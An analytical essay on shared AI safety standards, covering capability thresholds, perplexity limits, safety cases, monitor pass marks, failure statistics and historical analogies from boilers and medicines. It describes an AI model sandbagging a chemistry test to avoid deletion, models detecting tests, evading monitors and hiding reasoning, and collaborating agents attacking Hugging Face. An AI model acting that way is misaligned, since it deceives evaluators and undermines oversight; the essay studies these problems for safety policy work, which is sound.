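The companies' thresholds for biological weapons are fairly close. OpenAI's middle tier applies to a model that gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for models that significantly help people with a similar background to make or obtain such weapons and to deploy them. Most models would probably fall on the same side of both thresholds, though one that helped with production but not deployment might cross only OpenAI's. OpenAI also measures a model's help against the tools available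 in 2021. A company that instead compared Heron with today's search engines and free AI models would find that it added less danger.

The thresholds for automated AI research cannot be compared, because each company measures against its own staff and outsiders cannot convert one measure into the other. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's 2025 threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The policies also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

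Even with identical thresholds, Alder and Birch could get different results from the same test. Suppose the threshold for hacking is breaking into 10 of 20 well-defended systems. Alder gives Heron one attempt at each and it gets into 8. Birch allows ten attempts and it gets into 13. The standard therefore has to fix the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit and whether the testers first remove the training that makes Heron refuse such requests. (Whether any test like this measures danger well enough to carry a pass mark is a separate problem.)

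A common standard also needs a rule for doubtful results. OpenAI's framework treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and the company has sometimes counted a threshold as crossed because it could not rule that out. The final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is reasonable for one company, but two sensible committees could disagree about the same evidence.

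OpenAI's Astra model shows how much it matters whether a rule applies on suspicion or only after confirmation. OpenAI decided to slow its development on 7 August, when it only suspected that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. At that level, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* confirmed the level on 1 September, so a company whose policy required confirmation could have carried on for another 25 days.

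### Perplexity as a common measure

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that does not depend on guessing the dangers in advance. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests that developers compare how well their models predict text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the *i*-th token that actually appeared, its average loss over *N* tokens is

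*L* = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of roughly 2.7) and had fallen to about 0.76 (roughly 2.1) when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to common limits based on perplexity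 and other measurements, and not to cross the first limit until they meet a concrete milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Loss per token can't be compared directly between companies, because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page of code equally well, with a total loss of 210. One splits the page into 280 tokens and the other into 320, so their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.66. If developers had to stop when loss fell below 0.70, the second would have to stop and the first could continue. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to any such limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct, and they are right, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead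 of tokens gives both models in the example the same score.

Agreeing on the text is harder. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's curve on 4 December and noted that each developer measures on its own code, so the scales do not match. A common test would need text that no developer had trained on. Someone independent would have to write it, keep it secret and replace it regularly.

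The more serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on perplexity alone would have let through one of the largest advances of those years. Kaplan warns that such a limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

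A developer could also cheat by making its model look less capable than it is. Replying to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

These are strong objections to using perplexity as the only limit, but Pachocki does not propose that. Perplexity is useful as a trigger for closer inspection because it reflects efficiency gains that a computing threshold misses, and it gives a warning before anyone knows which new ability to test for.

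### Safety documents before training continues

Heron next goes into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

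Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in detail. The documents should cover three layers of protection:

- **Alignment training.** People and automated tools review the training data. Agents look for faulty tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and repair them. Researchers track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit.
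- **Containment.** The developer secures both the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model works) and the research systems around it, and keeps attacking them to find weaknesses. It stores tamper-proof records of everything that agents do in training, testing and internal use.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

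A second person then writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond to it. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If someone later discovers a flaw that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing every affected run.

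Much of this responds to the Hugging Face incident, in which staff noticed warning signs weeks before the company's leaders understood them. An automatic pause is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding what an alert means. The dissent report is also a good idea, since the people who write a safety case usually want the run to go ahead.

But for Alder and Birch to reach the same decision, their safety cases have to describe the same thing. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which they expect it to work. Alder might draw the boundary around one copy of Heron, and Birch around every copy running at the same time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, so an argument about a single agent could have been sound without covering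 what happened. A standard would have to define the boundary, the operating conditions and what counts as harm before anyone could use it to compare two safety cases.

### Monitoring as the first test

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, turned Pachocki's idea into two principles. The first is that limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities should rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold. The initial threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

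It makes sense for a common standard to start with monitoring, because most other safeguards are of little use if nobody notices that something has gone wrong. Monitoring is getting harder as models improve, so a limit tied to how well models can be monitored would be strictest when their capabilities had outpaced monitoring.

The test needs to measure at least the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches and the share of innocent sessions it flags. Suppose Alder hides 200 examples of known misbehaviour in Heron's activity records, and its monitor flags 194 of them, or 97%. If the monitor also flags 1% of innocent sessions and Heron runs a million sessions a day, there will be 10,000 false alarms a day, and Alder's staff will stop reading them. The standard would have to set a minimum for the misbehaviour caught, a maximum for false alarms and a deadline for a person to respond. Somebody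 other than Alder should write the 200 examples, or Alder could tune its monitor to them.

OpenAI's post contains none of these numbers. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the design, since a limit that rises only on evidence is still a limit, but it is accurate about the post's immediate effect, because nothing in it would have stopped any developer from doing anything on the day it appeared.

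### Protecting the weights and controlling internal use

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The EU Code requires each signatory to state which attackers it is defending against, and these must include insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. OpenAI's framework lists defences such as encryption, logs and approval of access by several people, but does not specify which attackers they should stop. Alder and Birch could both install everything on that list, and one's weights could still be much easier to steal than the other's. A standard could make their security comparable by naming the attacker and requiring an independent team with a fixed budget to attempt the theft.

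Heron may itself be the insider. It is already writing code on Alder's own computers, months before release. OpenAI's framework applies to models released to outsiders and only "in some cases internally". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, goes further, with separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. Models in research stay in sandboxes, while internal deployment calls for alignment tests and close monitoring.

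Two companies could easily disagree about when internal deployment begins. One might say it starts when all staff can use a model, and the other when the first team can. The model that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing, so rules that began at internal deployment would not have covered it under either definition. It would be safer to base the safeguards on what a model can access, such as the internet or the research cluster, than on what a company calls the stage.

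### Release and incident reports

The usual safeguards for release are quite well established. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan et al., 2026) describes five in current use: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring use, controlling who has access, and testing before release. A standard would have to specify which of these each threshold requires. Companies now often begin by giving a model to selected partners, so the standard would also have to specify whether giving Heron to fifty such partners counts as release.

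Under the Code, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, and normally brings in independent evaluators. The signatory can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. OpenAI's framework is looser and says the company "may" seek outside input. OpenAI does promise to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

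The Code comes closest to a common rule on incident reporting, because the deadlines are the same for every signatory. A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A model copying its own weights to an outside computer counts as a cybersecurity breach.

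But the five days start only when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. An engineer at Alder might see odd network traffic in May, and the executives might not connect it to an attack until July. A standard has to specify whose knowledge counts and require companies to investigate certain warning signs promptly, so that the limit means the same at Alder and Birch. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common reporting protocols, which could supply such rules. The protocols should also cover near misses, because an escape reveals the same weakness whether or not it does damage.

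### Heron's stop decision

A stop condition is a finding that obliges a developer to halt training, internal use or release until it resolves the problem. Under the Code, a signatory may proceed with development, use or sale only if it judges the risks acceptable. METR found that the companies' policies also include conditions for halting, generally when safeguards are not adequate to the risk, and there too the developer decides what is adequate.

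Suppose the common standard requires monitors to catch at least 95% of hidden misbehaviour. Heron has crossed the hacking threshold, 300 of Alder's engineers use it, and reinforcement learning is still under way. At the next scheduled check, Alder's monitor catches only 182 of 200 examples, or 91%, because Heron now does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Alder halts the run, cuts off Heron's access to the internet and the research cluster, and informs whoever oversees the standard. Alder's researchers develop a monitor that also reads the model's internal activity. It catches 196 of 200 new examples written by an outside evaluator, and the evaluator allows training to resume.

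Without the standard, Birch gets the same 91%, which is above its own pass mark of 90%, so it carries on without breaking any promise.

Alder's decision depended on three things that OpenAI's proposals leave unspecified: the threshold that made the monitoring test compulsory, the 95% pass mark and the evaluator's authority to decide. Under the September guidelines, everyone with a veto works for the company that would lose money by stopping. Auditors can examine the safety case, but Bu doesn't mention any power for them to block a run. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki does include outside checks, such as evaluators embedded in the companies.

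Deciding when a pause should end may be even harder. Stein-Perlman doubts that developers know how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even when it is, and would rather limit computing directly. Alder's new monitor passed a test made of known kinds of misbehaviour, but Heron might misbehave in a new way. If the standard required proof that it would not, the run might never restart, so whoever sets the pass mark also has to decide how much of that risk to accept.

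## Can safety be measured well enough to set a pass mark?

Developers can already measure some parts of safety well enough to set a pass mark, such as the share of known misbehaviour that a monitor catches. They cannot yet do this for the most important part, which is how often a capable model will do something catastrophic in real use. Rare failures of any kind are hard to estimate statistically, and AI adds a further difficulty because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

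A pass mark needs a defined harm, a tolerable frequency, and a test that predicts what will happen in real use. "Heron must be safe" specifies none of these. "Heron must not break into an outsider's computers more than once in a million sessions" specifies a harm and a frequency, but Alder still has to find a test.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose Alder picks *n* sessions at random from the kind of work Heron will do, runs them, and sees no break-ins. If the true chance of a break-in is *p* per session, the chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a run of luck that long would happen only 5% of the time:

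(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean sessions, Alder can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, Alder needs about three million sessions with no failures, or 4.7 million with one failure.

A limit of one break-in per million sessions would still allow an average of one a day if Heron handles a million sessions a day. To show that Heron would cause no more than one a year on average, Alder would need about 1.1 billion sessions without a break-in.

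Good models can also fail such a test. A model that breaks in once in ten million sessions is ten times safer than the one-in-a-million rule requires, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one break-in during the three million sessions. Its developer would reasonably want a second attempt. But a model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, so it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A standard therefore has to limit retries as well as set a pass mark.

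Ordinary percentages are much easier to establish. In the earlier example, Alder's new monitor caught 196 of 200 hidden examples. That is just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that it catches more than 95% of that kind of misbehaviour. Catching 195 would not have been enough.

### What aircraft engineers do about it

American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one per billion flight hours, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). By the rule above, showing that an aircraft meets this limit would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

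In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a software system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over five bug fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes in total, but finding the last bug would take hundreds of thousands of years.

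The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that at least two versions agree on. How much this helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. If they do, and each fails once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. But different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testers also can't rule out rare shared failures without the very long tests that the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

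Multiplying the failure rates of AI safeguards risks the same mistake. OpenAI's guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. If each let through one dangerous action in 1,000, and their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion dangerous actions. But if one in ten of the actions that got past the training also defeated the other two layers, all three would fail together once in 10,000. A capable model that was trying to escape could easily cause such a joint failure.

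Aviation compensates for the limits of testing by also relying on evidence from the design process. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers test propellers by firing birds at them, but they already have reasons to expect the propellers to survive. AI developers have much less evidence of this kind, because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line. OpenAI adds that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to apply a safety argument for one model to the next.

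AI has one advantage over aircraft, which is that copies cost little to make. A million copies of Heron could accumulate three billion hours of testing in about four months. Those hours would be strong evidence if they resembled real use.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike flight software, AI models sometimes behave better because they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, says it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

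Both Chinese and American models show signs of recognising safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November, describes more signs of such awareness, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. In some tests the model was also better at getting past monitors.

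A model can mislead its testers by behaving well because it recognises a test of behaviour, or by deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test. A hidden note said that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set, so its score would have been useless for judging whether it had crossed a capability threshold.

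A model's ability to recognise tests also undermines the statistics. Suppose Heron recognises 99% of its test sessions and behaves perfectly in all of those. Of three million clean sessions, only 30,000 show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. They support a claim of at most one break-in per 10,000 sessions, not one per million. If Heron recognised every test, the three million sessions would support no such claim. Alder cannot simply discard the sessions that Heron recognised, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

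A model that recognises a test may behave as it would anyway, or it may behave safely only because it is being tested. The test result looks the same in both cases.

More realistic tests help, since a fake file or an odd reply from a tool can reveal to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents search for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work largely avoids the problem of artificial tests and can measure common, minor failures quite well, but it is a poor way to measure the risk of catastrophe because it provides no data on catastrophes until one happens.

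### Different tasks and many agents

Even if a model never detected that it was being tested, it would be hard to certify, because its behaviour in one setting only weakly predicts its behaviour in another. An engineer who has seen a bridge carry 40 tonnes can assume that it will carry 20, but leading AI systems succeed at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, so Bengio and colleagues call their capabilities "jagged". Long also notes that safety engineers usually focus on a system's intended use. That works for a braking system, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and some of them intend harm.

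Large groups of agents add a further problem, because the formula 3/*n* assumes that trials are independent. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been collaborating beforehand. Their 898 tasks were therefore closer to one big trial than to 898 small ones.

To measure how a group behaves, testers have to count each run of the whole group as one trial. If Alder plans to use 1,000 copies of Heron together, it needs 300 clean runs of all 1,000 copies to show that fewer than 1% of such runs go wrong. That takes 300,000 agent sessions to support a fairly weak claim, which might not hold for 2,000 copies.

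### Numerical risk thresholds

One way to set a pass mark is with a risk threshold, which limits how likely a given harm may be. For example, it could set a maximum increase in the chance that criminals will use a model to do a certain amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues contrast risk thresholds with capability thresholds, which are easier to test but only loosely related to harm. A model's danger depends on its capabilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets defend themselves.

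Other industries have used such limits for decades. In the UK, nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk unacceptable if it has more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of killing a member of the public, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But regulators disagree on how much risk is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, limits range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

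A numerical risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the results. It also puts the risks from hacking and biological weapons on the same scale. Because the limit does not prescribe specific safeguards, developers can find cheaper ways to meet it.

The weakness is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. Suppose society will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that criminals use Heron to black out a city. Alder estimates that ten gangs a year will try, that each has a 1% chance of getting into the grid's controls, and that one in 20 of those break-ins causes a blackout. That gives 10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005 blackouts a year, which is 50 times the limit, so Alder's safeguards have to stop 98% of them. But if each of the three estimates could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anything from one blackout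 in 200,000 years to five a year, and Alder can't tell whether it needs no safeguards or has to keep Heron switched off.

That much uncertainty makes it tempting to choose convenient estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one person can skew the overall estimate, and that regulators check the results. They also see a problem with measuring only the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If Birch has released a dangerous model, Alder can argue that Heron adds little risk, and Birch can argue the same about its next model. A common standard would have to measure both companies' models against the same fixed baseline.

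They advise using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. This seems right for now. The blackout calculation is too uncertain to be the sole basis for approving or blocking a model, but it shows which estimates matter, and doing it requires Alder to write them down where others can dispute them.

### Safety cases

A safety case starts with an argument that a system is safe and uses tests as part of the evidence. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965. The developer states a claim, such as "Heron will not break out of the research cluster", splits it into smaller claims, and explains why the evidence supports each one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins and colleagues, mentions two kinds of argument that researchers have sketched for AI. These are inability arguments, that the model is too weak to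 do the harm, and control arguments, that the safeguards would stop the model even if it tried.

An inability argument or a control argument can avoid the need for millions of clean runs. For example, an inspector can check the cables to confirm that Heron's computers have no connection to the outside world. But inability arguments stop holding as models improve, and control arguments get harder to defend when a model is good at finding weaknesses in the controls.

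Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. A proper safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, while AI versions mostly argue at the end that the finished model passed its tests. One published example goes straight from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. It gives no reason to believe that the test was hard enough or that the model was trying, and the second is a serious question after the o3 chemistry test.

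*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) goes further and argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Safety engineers already call this "paper safety".

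In principle, if nobody can make a convincing case that a model is safe, the developer has not met its burden of proof and has to stop. Westover's objection amounts to a prediction that auditors will not enforce that rule. This is plausible, since a vague test gives them little to point to when they refuse approval. Westover also worries that safety cases could stop development for too long. Both errors are possible when approval depends on judgement instead of a known pass mark.

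Westover would prefer direct limits for now, such as a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, or a six-month delay before they may use a new model for that research. Such limits are much easier to define than safety, but they are cruder, since they would slow a careful company as much as a careless one. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power such a poor proxy for risk that it should only be used to select models for closer inspection. Their objection is weaker if the aim is to gain time for better measurement, because a delay does not have to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones.

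### The danger of fixing a poor test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Entrenching an ineffective common standard could do more than waste effort. If every developer has to pass the same test, each has a reason to train models to pass it. Scores then rise whether or not the models become safer, and a company whose model does damage can cite its certificate in its defence.

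In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, writes that training may already have simply taught models to game the existing alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra wants shared standards eventually, but thinks companies and outside investigators first need to publish far more of the underlying evidence. Competitors could then try one another's methods, and outside scientists could judge the evaluators.

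The usual reply is that standards can change. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI formally assesses its framework at least once a year. OpenAI must also revise its report on a model when further training changes the model's abilities or new connections to other software raise the risk. Requiring revisions after such changes is better than relying on a date alone. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. By September, OpenAI was reporting that its agents could do certain research jobs worth several days of skilled work. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but a test written in February for half-hour tasks would have been a poor guide long before an annual review was due.

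Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system. But if everything can change, Alder and Birch would again be choosing their own rules, and whoever revises a test can make it easier. A sensible compromise would specify which harm to prevent, how often it can be tolerated and who judges, and allow the tests to change. Where no good test exists, developers could all run the same trial tests and publish the results for a year before anyone sets a pass mark.

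Each test should also have an expiry date, and should lapse sooner if models begin to recognise it. The standard then needs a rule for when no replacement is ready. If developers may carry on in the meantime, they gain from every delay. Having to treat their models as having failed would instead give developers, who know most about testing frontier models, a strong reason to finish the new test on time.

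## How did steam boilers, medicines and aircraft come under common standards?

Deadly accidents pushed governments into regulating all three, but the first rules were often too weak to work. American steamboats got a federal safety law in 1838 and an effective one in 1852. From 1938, American drug companies had to show that new medicines were safe, and from 1962 that they worked. Aviation came under federal rules earlier in its development, because American aircraft makers and airlines asked for them in the 1920s, when many people were still afraid to fly. Amodei wants AI regulation to copy aviation, so it matters which parts of these systems made people safer and whether they would work for AI.

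### The steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852

Most steamboat explosions on the western rivers of the United States happened at or near the dock. Crews kept the fire burning during stops to save time, but the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) write in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that people on the rivers knew that low water was dangerous but not why.

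In 1830, an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people. Congress passed no rules, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that the water inside broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. But apart from publishing the report in its journal, the Institute printed only 500 copies, and few boatmen learned of it.

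The steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people, and Congress passed its first safety law that year. Local federal judges appointed inspectors to examine boilers twice a year. However, the law set no standard for passing, and the inspectors' only pay was the $5 that owners gave them for each inspection. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the law on explosions or deaths.

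The 1852 U.S. law created a federal inspection service, paid for by the government. It limited boilers to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors tested each one annually with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Every boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. The law barred officials from licensing any passenger steamboat that did not comply.

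Steamboat travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, largely because craftsmen kept making small improvements. Langlois and colleagues therefore compared explosions after the 1852 law with the number that the earlier trend predicted. Between 1853 and 1860, there were a little over a third as many explosions per mile travelled as predicted. The rate was 77% below the prediction in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860, so the law partly brought forward improvements that were already coming. A pump that kept working while boats were docked had also come into wide use just before 1852, and it may account for some of the drop.

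A common AI standard would repeat both mistakes of 1838 if it let developers choose their own pass marks and hire whichever auditor was easiest to please. The 1852 law also suggests why companies sometimes want regulation. Steamboat owners pushed for engineers to be licensed, and Langlois and colleagues think licensing may have offered them a way out of a prisoner's dilemma by removing the temptation to hire cheap, unqualified engineers.

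The pressure test seems to have worked even though people still disagreed about why boilers exploded. That is encouraging for AI because it suggests that a useful test doesn't require a full theory of why failures happen. But a boiler cannot recognise an inspection, and one that holds 165 pounds in the test will very probably hold 110 the next day. AI developers do not yet have a test that is harsher than real use and whose result carries over to all milder conditions.

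### How the boiler code spread from state to state

The steamboat laws did not cover factories. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States and killed 259 people, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

Insurers began inspecting boilers before most states did. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866. By about 1916, boiler insurers were spending roughly half of their premium income on inspections, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. Better inspection reduced the share of premiums that went on claims. In 1915, inspectors found about 179,000 defects, of which 22,000 were dangerous. But insurers had no power over factories that did not buy insurance.

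On 20 March 1905, staff at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, began using an old reserve boiler that the chief engineer did not trust. It exploded and started a fire, and 58 people died. Massachusetts then set up a Board of Boiler Rules, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, an association of boiler officials. Massachusetts wrote the first state boiler code, and Ohio and other states followed with their own.

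This was good for safety but a nuisance for manufacturers, because a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* cites a campaigner for uniform laws who had seen a boiler with 22 official stamps on it.

In 1911, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee to write a single boiler code. Its members included boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, professors and an insurance engineer. The committee published 114 small pages of rules in 1915. ASME could not force anyone to follow them, so the code became binding only as states wrote it into law. Wisconsin's own code took effect in January 1915, and by November the state's Industrial Commission had amended it to bring it closer to ASME's.

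In California, boiler manufacturers worried that a national code would let eastern companies take over the market. The state adopted it anyway, from 1917. Cook reports in *A Century as a Jurisdiction* that the leading Californian manufacturer built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, and 30% more cheaply. The First World War probably helped sales, but one would expect costs to fall when a factory can build to one design. In 1919, state and city officials founded the National Board so they could accept one another's inspections.

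South Carolina did not pass a boiler safety law until 2005. Legislators had introduced 20 bills over 30 years, and businesses that used boilers and other pressurised equipment had opposed them. The law left out pressure vessels, such as compressed-air tanks, and required many manufacturers and power companies only to file inspection reports. By then insurers did about 80% of official boiler inspections nationwide, according to Claims Journal (2005).

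AI developers also complain about conflicting state laws, and a shared technical text that each state can adopt is a proven way to deal with such conflicts. But the last states took 90 years to adopt the boiler code. That delay was tolerable because a bad boiler in South Carolina mostly endangered people in that state, whereas a dangerous AI system could do damage anywhere with an internet connection.

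### Medicines and the burden of proof

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had until then taken safely as tablets or powder. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died.

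Selling an untested drug was legal at the time, as *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, could seize Massengill's stock only because the label called the drug an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to recover it. A bill to replace the old drug law passed in June 1938, after being stuck in Congress for five years. Companies now had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but they could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

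Thalidomide nearly went on sale in the United States because a company could start selling a new drug unless a reviewer intervened within 60 days. The William S. Merrell Company's application to sell the sedative went to Frances Kelsey, one of only seven full-time and four part-time staff who reviewed all new drugs. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) notes that she did not necessarily think the drug was unsafe. Merrell had not proved that it was safe, so at the end of the 60 days she asked for better evidence. In other countries, thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs because their mothers had taken thalidomide.

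Some American women took thalidomide too, because Merrell had given it to 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge. Peltzman, an economist who studied the 1962 law, notes that companies' distribution of experimental drugs was only lightly regulated. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports that 17 American infants were born with deformities linked to the drug.

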